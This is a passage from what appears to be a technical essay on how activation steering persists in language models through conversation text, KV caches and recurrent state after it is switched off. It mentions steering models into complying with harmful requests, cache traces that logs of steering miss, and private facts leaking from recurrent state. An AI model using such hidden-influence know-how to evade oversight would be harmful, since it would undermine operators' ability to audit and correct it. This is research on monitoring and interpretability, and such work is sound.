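With an error-free history, the largest models tested, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models handled long conversations better, but their size did not prevent this decline. The researchers' explanation is that a model generates the continuation it predicts is most likely, and a history with many errors is most likely to continue with more errors.

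Serval's counter failed differently, because the model kept adding one correctly but started from a false value. The scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues would count that as correct. Either problem could occur in a steered session. An assistant might reason soundly from one false statement, or it might pick up a careless manner and make new mistakes on unrelated matters.

Thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, removed the effect in the running-total task. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, or that the models may process each turn more independently because the software drops the reasoning from previous turns. The models'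 reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

This is encouraging because many current models reason before they answer, but it may not hold for other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had thinking switched on, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, when it lost 27 points in the spatial reasoning test. However, that experiment planted an answer to the question the model had to solve, which is a stronger influence than wrong totals from earlier turns.

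A sliding context window, which keeps only the most recent turns, is a simpler measure that also worked. Sinha and colleagues found that the smaller the window, the longer Gemma 3 12B kept going without a mistake, presumably because the window contained fewer of its own errors. The method suits a running total, where the previous turn contains everything needed, but for an office assistant it could remove the contract as well as the errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first but used up their context window, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models.

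Serval's later, related test on one of the same model families, though not a full replication, adds some evidence on correction. When an accurate reminder of the count preceded every message, the altered counter was right again within one or two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less dependable. In a harder version, with irrelevant text before each record, Serval gave one reminder after the first counting error. Of 15 runs that could be analysed, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, four recovered and later relapsed, five never recovered, and two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge.

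Serval also found that one kind of error, failing to recognise repeated records, became more frequent late in the task even when the history contained no mistakes. The numbers were small, but the result suggests that some late failures in long sessions don't come from self-conditioning.

Outside the laboratory task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes. Classifying the failures involved a good deal of judgement.

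### Replaying conversations with edited replies

Planting errors shows that bad replies can do harm, but reveals little about how much a model's ordinary replies matter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this by removing what models had actually written. Five models worked on 627 assignments from six families of tasks, while a simulated user gradually revealed the requirements. The models scored 0.137 to 0.224 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they received the full instructions at once.

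The researchers then replayed the conversations. They kept every user message, replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041), from 0.550 to 0.577.

The edit also shortened the history, which can help by itself, so the researchers ran a second version that repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations compared, the short replacement raised the score by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. Shortening alone therefore can't explain the gain, though a history with hundreds of repetitions of one word is unusual.

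The small average gain of 0.027 is the net result of much larger gains and losses. Removing the earlier replies raised the score by 0.223 in tasks that involved calling functions. It lowered the score by 0.133 in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower overall without its earlier replies. In tasks graded pass or fail, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into passes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures.

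To find out which replies mattered, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations that had gone clearly worse than the single-message version. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and let the model continue from there, with the user's later messages unchanged. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the outcome. But replacing the reply made no difference at 57.6% of the positions tested, improved the outcome at 31.5% and worsened it at 10.8%.

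The 63.7% figure shows that a single reply can decide a conversation's outcome, but it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in general. The researchers had chosen conversations that went badly, and in pass-or-fail tasks a failed conversation can only stay the same or improve. They also tried about six positions per conversation, which made it more likely that at least one replacement would change the outcome by chance. When they repeated the most effective replacement in 60 of the conversations, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

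How close a reply was to the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on its effect (correlation −0.005), so the steered reply that did the damage may as easily be an early one as a recent one. In Qwen3-14B, the model whose internals the researchers examined, the amount of attention a reply received did not predict whether replacing it would change the outcome.

Similar problems occur in conversations with real users. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to plot data using a method called UMAP, and later asked for code using another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting from its earlier reply, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was left out of the context. But the researchers also found that 36.4% of users' follow-up messages could be answered without any of the earlier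 conversation, and that the quality of replies often held up when they cut most of the history. A steered reply therefore has little opportunity to affect many later turns.

### When the text does not carry a behaviour forward

Even a direct instruction can lose its influence within ten turns. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on a steering method, compares ways of making a model express a chosen concept over ten turns. When an instruction in the user's first message was the only mention of the concept, the model's score for expressing it had fallen to 0.14 by turn 10, even though the instruction and all the earlier replies were still in the conversation. The score with no steering was about the same (0.16), so the earlier text no longer had a measurable effect. Steering every token kept the score at 0.69.

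Models can also recover from an error within a single answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered one step of a model's correct reasoning and had the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong final answer in about 28% of cases. The model corrected the error in 27% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45%.

The content of a conversation can affect whether a model keeps a persona. The agent in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* lost its persona once the system prompt stopped supplying it, even after 15 further turns, all of which were automated status checks. But when the last exchange before the prompt was lost was a conversation with a person, with many references to the persona, the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions. After a single status check, something went wrong in all ten sessions.

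The same experiments show that a tester can easily miss a change, because whether a behaviour appears to have survived can depend on which question the tester asks. In one version, the user's message didn't mention the persona by name, and all ten agents chatted normally, as though nothing had changed. But when asked whom the user was talking to, all ten gave the name of the underlying model.

These results suggest that a specific claim persists when a later task needs it and nothing prompts the model to check it. A general manner, such as a warm tone or a readiness to commit, seems to depend more on whether the following turns continue it. This is an inference from different kinds of experiments, and nobody appears to have directly compared how claims and manner persist in a steered session.

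### The assistant's 30 days

The office assistant's reply fits the pattern in which carry-over is strongest. Under steering, the assistant said the notice period was 30 days. The manager then asked it to cancel the contract, which requires a notice period, but didn't ask what the period was. The assistant could take the answer from its own last message, much as Qwen3-8B took the next number from its own previous line.

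Both versions of the contract are also in the history, because the assistant found them before the operator switched steering on. The unsteered model could therefore notice the conflict, but it may not. Models still went wrong in the running-total task, where the dictionary was always in view, and in the spatial reasoning test, where the question was. A model that reasons before it acts might go back to the documents, or it might reason about how to word the e-mail and never return to the notice period.

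If the manager had instead asked for a reminder about the office party, the steered sentence would probably not have affected the reply. But the mistake would still have been in the conversation, where it could affect the answer to a later question about the cleaning firm.

Each time the assistant repeats the 30-day notice period, that figure could become harder to dislodge. If the assistant repeats it in a draft and again when confirming the cancellation, the history contains three statements that seem to support one another but all trace back to the same steered reply. Asking again how long the notice period is would then be a poor check, since models tend to repeat an answer they have already given, whether or not it is right. It would be better to ask the assistant to list what each version of the contract says, because that directs it back to the documents.

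The steered reply did harm partly by not mentioning the second version. The planted-error experiments used false statements that a scorer could mark as wrong, so they provide little evidence about omissions. Like the fixed scripts described earlier, they also leave out the user's reaction.

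## How cached activations keep a trace when the text is unchanged

Suppose the office assistant would have given exactly the same reply about the notice period without steering. There would be no text carry-over, but there could still be cache residue, because later tokens would attend to the keys and values that the model computed for that reply while the steering vector was on.

### Without steering, the text determines the cache

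Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that the cache after each new token depends only on the cache before it and on the token itself:

next cache = φ(current cache, new token)

Here φ stands for the model's own computation, which its weights determine. Every conversation starts from an empty cache, so anyone with the text and the model can compute the whole cache. Two sessions with the same text have the same cache, apart from small rounding differences, and rebuilding a cache from its text reproduces it.

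Steering adds another input:

next cache = φ(current cache, new token, α)

With steering, the same text can produce different caches, depending on what α was when the model processed each token. Setting α to zero restores the original φ, but φ then continues from the altered cache. The altered entries stay altered because later tokens never change earlier entries.

### How the change spreads to unsteered tokens

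Suppose an operator adds αv to the residual stream of a single token, at position t, just after layer ℓ. If A and B are the learned matrices that produce keys and values, the formulas in *InfoFlow KV* (2026) give, at layer ℓ+1,

kₜ = A(hₜ + αv) = Ahₜ + αAv

uₜ = B(hₜ + αv) = Bhₜ + αBv

So the key shifts by αAv and the value by αBv. Most models rescale the residual stream before this step, which changes the size of the shifts but removes them only if v points in the same direction as hₜ. The layers above ℓ+1 also store altered keys and values for this token, because the residual stream carries the change upwards. Layers 1 to ℓ processed the token before the operator added the vector, so their entries stay the same.

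The operator then switches steering off, and the model processes token t+1. Up to layer ℓ, the cached keys and values are unaltered, so the token enters layer ℓ+1 with the same residual stream it would have had without steering. Its key and value at that layer are therefore normal. But the attention step in layer ℓ+1 also reads the altered key and value of token t, which changes the residual stream of token t+1 entering layer ℓ+2. From that layer upwards, the keys and values of token t+1 are altered too, even though steering was off when the model computed them.

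The same happens to every later token:

| Token | Layers 1 to ℓ | Layer ℓ+1 | Layer ℓ+2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before t | Same | Same | Same |
| t (steered) | Same | Altered | Altered |
| After t (unsteered) | Same | Same | Altered |

Steering that starts at a lower layer affects more of the cache. A vector added after the final layer doesn't change the cache, because there is no later layer to store its effects.

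Deleting only the steered entries is therefore not enough. In the office example, after the switch-off, the manager asked to cancel the contract, but the model attended to the steered reply while processing that request. If the operator deleted the reply's keys and values, the keys and values for the manager's message would still carry some of the steering. To remove the residue, the operator has to discard and recompute the cache from the first steered token onwards, but can keep everything before it.

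*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) describes a related method that guides a model by inserting special tokens partway up the network and refreshing them at intervals. Each refresh recomputes keys and values in every layer above the insertion point, but only at the inserted positions. By the reasoning above, the cached keys and values for the words the model wrote between two refreshes presumably keep traces of the older guidance.

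### A fixed conversation with two different caches

The derivation shows that a trace must exist, but the trace could be too small to matter. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model. They made steering vectors for nine concepts, including cats, love, death and programming, by contrasting prompts to talk about the concept with prompts to talk about anything.

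The researchers wrote the conversation in advance, including the assistant's first message. In the first turn, the user explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" into the model's activations, and the assistant replied. The model processed this turn with a vector added at layers 21 to 42, so the cache filled with steered keys and values. The researchers then removed the vector and added a second user message asking whether the model detected an injected thought. They began the reply with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that "yes" came next.

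The model generated no text while the vector was on, so there was no odd wording from which it could infer the steering. The comparison runs used the same text without steering, which gives the same cache as recomputing it would. Any systematic difference between the steered and unsteered runs had to come from the cache.

With no further information in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without steering and 0.3% after steering. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how a cache can carry information about earlier processing and quoted the abstract of a study in which models sometimes noticed injected concepts. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without steering and 39.9% after steering.

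Control questions tested whether the altered cache made the model more likely to say "yes" in general. The probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers. It changed by up to 8.0 points on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, it changed more on the questions people often get wrong than on the question about injected thoughts, but not in the condition that gave 39.9%.

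That last group complicates a claim about introspection, but it may be the study's most useful result on cache residue. It suggests that steering towards a concept such as music or bread can shift the model's answer to an unrelated question after the vector is removed. The shift appeared where the model was unsure to begin with.

The direction of the vector mattered as well as its size. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 percentage points on average across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. One prompt was an exception, with a rise of 10.9 points from random vectors and 45.1 from concept vectors.

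The cache also held information about which concept the researchers had used. In a separate test, the model had to give the concept's number from a list of all nine, shuffled each time. Picking out one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits of information. The best of 24 prompts, which used poetic language and a text on the history of introspection in psychology, yielded 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine concepts down to three. The prompt that gave the 39.9% figure yielded 1.05 bits. Some concepts left a much clearer trace than others. With the best prompt, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time and never identified cats or bread.

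The researchers obtained these figures for the nine concepts by converting the residual stream at layer 62 directly into word probabilities. The signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A cache can therefore hold a clear trace that barely shows in the model's answer, so someone who checks only the output may miss it.

Two larger models gave mixed results. The table shows accuracy at telling steered from unsteered conversations, where 50% is chance.

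| Model | No document | With the explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document helped both Qwen models, but it made the Llama model answer "yes" in 97% of the unsteered conversations. How a trace affects the answer evidently depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

Other researchers dispute whether results like these show introspection. One objection is that they show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, but it doesn't matter here because cache residue requires only persistence. A bigger reservation is that the experimental conditions made a trace easier to find. The steering was strong, covered a third of the layers for a whole turn, and was followed by a direct question about it.

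The same group also ran an exploratory test without a steering vector. They built the first turn's cache with a version of the model that other researchers had fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour, then continued with the original model. The probability of "yes" rose by 11.9 points on debatable questions and by only 0.8 on questions about the intervention. This preliminary result suggests that swapping models during a conversation can also leave a trace of the first model if the cache is kept.

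### A different second digit

Cache residue can also change the answer to an ordinary request. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick a whole number from 1 to 30, and it picked 17. They then raised the activation of one neuron in layer 29, only at the last position before the answer. A neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so this was activation steering at a single position.

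The first digit was 1 with or without the edit, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. From then on, the two runs had the same text and the same unmodified model. Yet the unedited run answered 17 and the edited run answered 15. For the second digit, 7 was about 1.5 times as likely as 5 in the unedited run, while 5 was about 3% more likely than 7 in the edited run.

The saved activations matched the derivation. Before the model processed the shared digit, the two caches differed only at the edited position in layers 30 to 35, the layers above the edit.

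Huang and Liu then swapped cached entries between the runs. Exchanging all the keys and values from layers 30 to 35 at the edited position made each run behave exactly like the other, as expected if those entries carry the whole difference. Swapping only the entries from layers 32 and 33 shifted the log-odds between 7 and 5 by about 68% of the full difference. Putting the clean entries from these two layers into the edited run restored 17, but putting the altered entries into the unedited run didn't produce 15.

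The outcomes differed because the edited run was so close to a tie that even a partial repair restored the original answer. From the final answers alone, the partial swap would have seemed to work in one direction and fail in the other, although it moved the balance by a similar amount in both.

The answer can change from 17 to 15, but this is not typical. The researchers measured 199 conditions across 18 prompts, and the most likely answer changed in only one of them. They then chose that prompt for the detailed study. The edit reduced the model's preference for 17 over 15 in all 18 prompts, but the preference was unusually weak in the chosen one.

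On new wordings, the influence remained but the answer stayed at 17. For "Select a single integer from 1 through 30, inclusive", a slightly stronger edit reduced the odds of 7 over 5 from about 56,000:1 to about 39,000:1. The researchers then wrote twelve more wordings, but only one met their conditions for the test, mainly because the model chose a different number for most of the others. For that wording, the odds fell from about 350:1 to about 230:1.

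A residue of this size would matter only when the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. This might have been true of the office assistant, which had two unsigned contracts with different notice periods. If so, the residue could shift a later answer towards 30 or 90 days, even if the conversation never mentioned either figure again.

### Steering through the cache on purpose

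Some researchers use the cache as the place to steer. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let the model process a prompt normally and then edit the stored key and value of one token, at every layer:

k ← k + c₁s₁

u ← u + c₂s₂

The vectors s₁ and s₂ come from comparing examples that include step-by-step reasoning with examples that give only the answer, and c₁ and c₂ set the strength. The edit happens once, before the model writes anything.

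The intervention lengthened Llama-3.2-1B's answers from an average of 122 tokens to 291 across four reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy improved less consistently. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on school maths problems, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rose from 66.2% to 73.6% on a set of harder maths problems. Vectors for particular reasoning styles had uneven success in a very small model. For example, 95% of answers followed a numbered-steps format, but only 15% followed one with labelled premises.

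Belitsky and colleagues also explain how this differs from ordinary activation steering. A vector added to the residual stream spreads upwards through the layers and forwards to later tokens, and it can build up if the operator adds it at every step. An edit to a finished cache entry can't spread upwards at its own position, because the model has already processed that token, so it has an effect only when later tokens attend to it.

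This is good evidence that a few altered cache entries can influence a whole answer, but it is a poor guide to the size of accidental residue, because the researchers chose the vectors, strengths and token for their effect. They also edited the entries for only one token, whereas a steered reply may leave altered entries for hundreds. Their results combine the effects of the cache and the generated text. Once the model has written "Step 1", those words make "Step 2" more likely, so separating the two influences takes a different kind of experiment.

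### Why the values matter more than the keys

Steering could leave a trace through altered keys, which redirect later attention, or through altered values, which change the information that later tokens receive.

In the number experiment, swapping only the values in layers 32 and 33 produced about 54% of the full shift, while swapping only the keys in those layers produced about 14%.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to comply with harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. At each step, they first ran the model without steering and saved its attention scores, which depend on queries and keys. They then ran it with steering but replaced its attention scores with the saved ones. In a second version, they froze the values instead of the attention scores.

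Freezing the scores reduced the effect of steering by an average of 8.83 percentage points, while freezing the values reduced it by 64. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, steering led the model to comply with 80% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 74% with frozen scores and to 6% with frozen values.

The MLPs also contribute to the effect, which fell by 45 points on average when Cheng and colleagues removed the vector from the input to every MLP but left it in the residual stream. They tested only refusal and kept the vector on throughout, so the study doesn't measure what remains after steering is switched off. But if steering works mainly by changing values while it is on, the trace it leaves is probably mostly changed values too.

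Experiments with direct cache edits support this. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), changing both keys and values reduced coherence to 27%. Changing only the values worked, and editing just the middle third of the layers had as much effect as editing all of them. One likely reason the key edits caused problems is that many models rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so adding the same vector to every stored key disrupts the matching between queries and keys. Values are not rotated. Belitsky and colleagues did edit keys successfully, but only at a single token and with a small coefficient.

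If the keys hardly matter, the attention formula gives a rough estimate of the residue. Suppose steering shifted the value of every token in a reply by the same amount, αBv. When a later token reads them, its attention output shifts by

(share of attention on the steered tokens) × αBv

With a 40% attention share, the shift is 0.4αBv, and with a 2% share it is 0.02αBv. These figures cover only the direct effect at layer ℓ+1, but they suggest that residue should be strongest when a later message leads the model to attend closely to the steered reply. A request to cancel the contract might do so, while a question about the office party probably wouldn't.

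### Models that keep a running state

Some recent models have a second kind of stored state. In hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, some or all layers use a recurrent state, a table of numbers whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets. Each new token updates the table instead of adding an entry of its own. *ReplaySSM* (2026) gives the update used in Mamba-2, one common design:

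Sₜ = γₜSₜ₋₁ + uₜkₜᵀ

Here S is the state, and γₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the old state remains. The last term adds the new token's value to the state in a pattern set by its key.

If steering changes what token t writes by an amount D, then n tokens later that change is still in the state, reduced to

γₜ₊₁ × γₜ₊₂ × … × γₜ₊ₙ × D

If the decay factor γ were always 0.99, about 37% of steering's change to the state would remain after 100 tokens and less than 1% after 500. Real models compute a new γ for each token, so some content fades quickly and some barely fades. Gated DeltaNet, the design in Qwen3.5, also removes part of what the state already stores under a token's key before adding that token's content. A later token with a similar key can therefore overwrite what a steered token stored. As with the attention cache, the altered state affects the computation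 at later tokens, and those effects carry into the layers above.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses this kind of persistence deliberately, aiming to make models less likely to give in to a user's pressure. While the model reads the prompt, the method changes how strongly tokens are written to the state, weakening some and strengthening others. It stops making changes once the model starts to answer, but the answer begins from the altered state.

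Information in a recurrent state can last well beyond a few tokens. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-2B a private fact with four possible values, followed by 24 turns of unrelated conversation. From a small sample of the state, a classifier identified the fact 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% in matched conversations that had never contained it. They also copied the state from one conversation into another that had a different instruction, leaving the attention cache alone. This shifted the next decision towards the first conversation's instruction in all 384 pairs, multiplying the odds of the decision it called for by about six on average. The information came from text, not steering, but steered content enters the state through the same updates.

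The recurrent state and the attention cache may also preserve different things. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) combined the attention cache from one conversation with the recurrent state from another. Each conversation contained a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. In at least 99% of cases, the model took the dictionary fact from the conversation that supplied the cache and the language from the one that supplied the state. When they kept only the attention cache, the model could name the required language but almost never answered in it.

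These results come from small models following written instructions, so they may not carry over to steering. If they do, a steered claim, such as the 30-day notice period, would persist mainly through the attention cache. A steered manner, such as unusual confidence, could survive in the recurrent state even after the operator rebuilt the attention cache.

Deleting the conversation's text may not help either if the server keeps the state. *LatentPort* (2026) transferred recurrent state from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model could then use information from a conversation it had never processed.

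Removing steering from a recurrent state is harder than removing it from an attention cache. An attention cache has separate entries for each token, so an operator can delete every entry from the first steered token onward. As Fu and colleagues point out, each number in a recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, so there is no single entry to delete. The operator has to either restore a copy of the state from before steering began or process the conversation again from the start.

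## How long a brief intervention lasts, and what carries it

In an ordinary session, steering changes both the text and the cache, because altered activations lead to different words. Experiments with very short bursts of steering show that the combined effect can last for a whole answer after the vector is removed. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the words and how much from the cache.

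### Steering only the end of the prompt

Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, adds the vector for a set number of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. The one-token version steers only that token, so the model writes the entire answer with steering off. The five-token version also steers the first four tokens of the answer.

They compared both versions against steering throughout the answer, using four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks concerned behaviour (refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely), and the other two concerned how the model formats its final answer to a maths problem. For each method, they used 50 separate examples to find the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

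Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and damaged general capability less. Continuous steering gave stronger control in some settings. Prompting also worked well for sentiment and politeness, but steering did better on refusals.

In one example, the prompt asked for instructions to make a synthetic opioid. Steered only at the last prompt token, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The text alone could explain why the refusal continued after steering stopped, since an answer that opens with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

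The format tasks are harder to explain. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and had to end with a line stating the answer, boxed in one task and in plain text in the other. The steering vector came from comparing the same problems with and without an instruction about the format. Only the last line counted, but steering at the very start still influenced it. The plain-text task is more striking because models tend to box their maths answers, and a written instruction was less effective at stopping them.

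If the reasoning between the prompt and the last line is ordinary algebra with no hint of the format, the altered cache entries at the end of the prompt may plausibly carry the effect, since the model can attend to them when it writes the last line. But the model may also have stated the format early on, or written in a plainer style throughout. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments can't distinguish whether steering changes a lasting internal state or the generated tokens carry the effect.

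Either way, a log of when steering was on can miss text that the steering affected. If the office assistant's operator had used one-token steering, a per-token log of α would show zero for every word of the reply about the notice period. To find the affected text, the operator would have to mark everything after the first steered token, including text the model wrote with the vector off.

### Trading strength for duration

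A stronger push at one token can partly replace a weaker push at many. The reason follows from the attention formula. If steering adds αv at a set of positions S, and the attention weights stay the same, a later token's attention output shifts in proportion to α times its total attention on S. Adding βv at a single position j shifts the output in proportion to β times the attention on j alone. The two shifts are equal when

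β = α × (Σ aᵢ over the positions in S) / aⱼ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on position i. Suppose a later token gives 40% of its attention to 128 steered positions, and 5% to the last prompt token, which is one of them. Steering only that token then needs eight times the strength. (These percentages are invented.)

Zhu and Zhu tested the formula on 100 examples by comparing steering at 128 positions with steering at one. The predicted strength matched the attention output more closely than the other strengths they tried. The match is only approximate because steering also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights. It also holds for only one attention head at one later position. Other heads and later tokens will have different attention weights and need a different β.

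A setting that matches attention output well isn't necessarily the best one for behaviour. Continuous steering also changes each new token directly, and a single strong intervention that reproduced all its effects might also reproduce its damage to capability. In OLMo 3 7B, raising the strength made up for some of the control lost by steering fewer tokens. With continuous steering, extra strength improved safety only a little and reduced capability a lot.

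Operators can also fade the vector out. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes starting an answer with strong steering and weakening it gradually, and reports that this reduces the repetition that constant steering causes. Zhu and Zhu compared short prefixes with linear fading, exponential fading, and two methods that adapt the strength at each token. Several of the alternatives gave more control than a short prefix, but none was consistently better on both control and capability.

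Linear fading switches steering off at a definite token, but exponential fading never fully does, so a session could run for hundreds of tokens with a small but nonzero α. COAST, another method in the comparison, is one of the variants that a setting of zero doesn't turn off, because it sets the angle between the activation and the steering direction.

### Crossing the text with the cache

An experiment could separate the two carriers by crossing steered or clean text with a steered or clean cache. For the format task, it might go like this:

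1. Run a maths problem once with the vector on at the last prompt token and once without it. Keep the first 200 tokens of each answer.
2. Process each of these two texts twice, once with the vector on at the last prompt token and once with it off. This gives four combinations of text and cache.
3. Let the unsteered model finish the answer from each combination, and count how often the last line has the target format.

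The percentages in this table are invented to show how to read the result.

| | Cache computed with steering | Cache computed without steering |
|---|---|---|
| Steered text | Ordinary switch-off: 80% | Text carry-over alone: 50% |
| Clean text | Cache residue alone: 30% | Never-steered baseline: 10% |

Here the steered text alone adds 40 percentage points to the baseline and the steered cache alone adds 20. Together they add 70, which is 10 more than the sum, so each has a larger effect when the other is present. Recomputing the cache after an ordinary switch-off would lower the figure from 80% to 50%, and the operator would have to change the text to remove the remaining effect. If both figures in the top row were 80% and both in the bottom row were 10%, the text would account for the whole effect, so recomputing the cache would not reduce it.

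The clean-text, steered-cache cell is the unusual one, combining an answer that the unsteered model wrote with activations that push towards something else. No prompt could create this combination. *Knowledge Packs*, which edits cached values directly, likewise notes that no sequence of tokens would produce the resulting cache. The experimenter has to run the clean text through the model while the vector is on.

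That cell is also hard to interpret because cache residue can change the text the model writes. In Huang and Liu's number experiment, the altered cache changed the second digit of an answer, and the new digit would then have been part of the text for anything the model wrote next. So if the model writes another 500 tokens from a steered cache, the final format reflects both the cache's direct influence and the influence of the new words it produced. Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache directly, and their results mix the two influences in the same way.

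One remedy is to measure the probabilities of the next token, before any new text exists. Another is to repeat the experiment with cuts after, say, 1, 20 and 200 tokens. If the cache matters a lot after one token but hardly at all after 200, while the text matters more and more, then the cache starts the effect and the text sustains it. I would guess that many refusals work this way, but the format task could easily be different.

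### Which cells existing studies fill

Most of the experiments compare two cells at a time. Prefix Steering compares an ordinary switch-off with a session that had no steering, so both the text and the cache differ. The empathy dialogues of Chebrolu and colleagues, in which steering stopped after the first turn, make the same comparison. Experiments with planted errors, such as those on self-conditioning, change the text and leave the cache consistent with it. They resemble the comparison between steered and clean text with an unsteered cache, except that the experimenters wrote the altered text. The latent introspection and number experiments keep the text the same and change the cache.

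Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe another case of clean text with an altered cache. They fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activation at the token for the current bit so that it represented the opposite value, but they left the token itself unchanged, so the text still showed the correct bit.

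The model then applied the next move to the edited value. In the two versions of the task, its next bit matched the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar edits in random directions. In a second model family, the figures were 93% and 94%. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly, so the edit behaved like a stored value rather than a push towards a particular answer. In one version, blocking a single attention link from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next bit removed 94% of the effect, as expected if later tokens read the edit from the cache.

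In another test, the model wrote out the series of states itself, and its final answer followed the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases. By then, the later states it had written were wrong too, so the text partly carried the effect.

These models had learned to write each state and use it for the next step. The same edit had no such effect on the original model or on one trained to give only the final answer. A steered sentence in an ordinary chat probably doesn't contain a value that is so easy to read. Still, the experiment shows that the cache can influence more than close decisions like the choice between 17 and 15.

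None of these studies tests all four conditions with the same prompts, vector and outcome, so we cannot combine their figures to estimate how much of the effect each carrier accounts for.

### Adding a vector and subtracting it again

The idea that steering puts the model into a lasting internal state has another testable consequence. If the layers above the steered one quickly turn the vector into a state of their own, the effect should survive when an experimenter takes the original vector away. Shih and colleagues tested this within a single pass through the network. They added a vector at its usual layer, let some of the later layers run, and then subtracted the same vector:

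h ← h + αv at layer ℓ, then h ← h − αv at a later layer m

The residual stream carries αv upwards unchanged, so subtracting αv after layer m removes exactly what the experimenter added at layer ℓ. The subtraction does not remove what layers ℓ+1 to m added to the stream in response to αv.

The vectors came from demonstrations of simple word tasks, such as translating English into Spanish or putting verbs into the past tense. The researchers averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts with correct examples, then added the result to prompts with scrambled examples. Across two models, 14 vectors clearly affected the answer. For all 14, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest subtractions that left much of the effect in place were at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, and at layers 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. By those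 depths, comparison vectors of matched size were also affecting the answer, so the late survival isn't good evidence that the model had formed a separate representation of the task.

So an edit need not become self-sustaining at once. For most of the network's depth, the effect depended on the vector still being there.

Prefix Steering can have a lasting effect after the operator switches it off, even if no layer ever converts the vector into a stable state. The test does not rule this out, because it concerns depth within one pass rather than change over time. Setting α to zero for the next token does not undo the steering at the previous one. The vector has already passed through all the layers at that token, influenced the choice of the next word and altered the stored keys and values.

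A related result from the same researchers is evidence against one version of the internal-state explanation, in which steering recreates the activation the model would have if it were doing the task naturally. They copied the activation from a prompt with correct examples into the scrambled prompt, at one layer and one token. This produced less than 2% of the effect they got by copying the activations at all the remaining layers. The steering vectors produced 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the two prompts. At natural size, they did almost nothing. The researchers tested only one layer and one task per model in this experiment, so a natural state could still exist across several layers or tokens.

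### What longer conversations can tell

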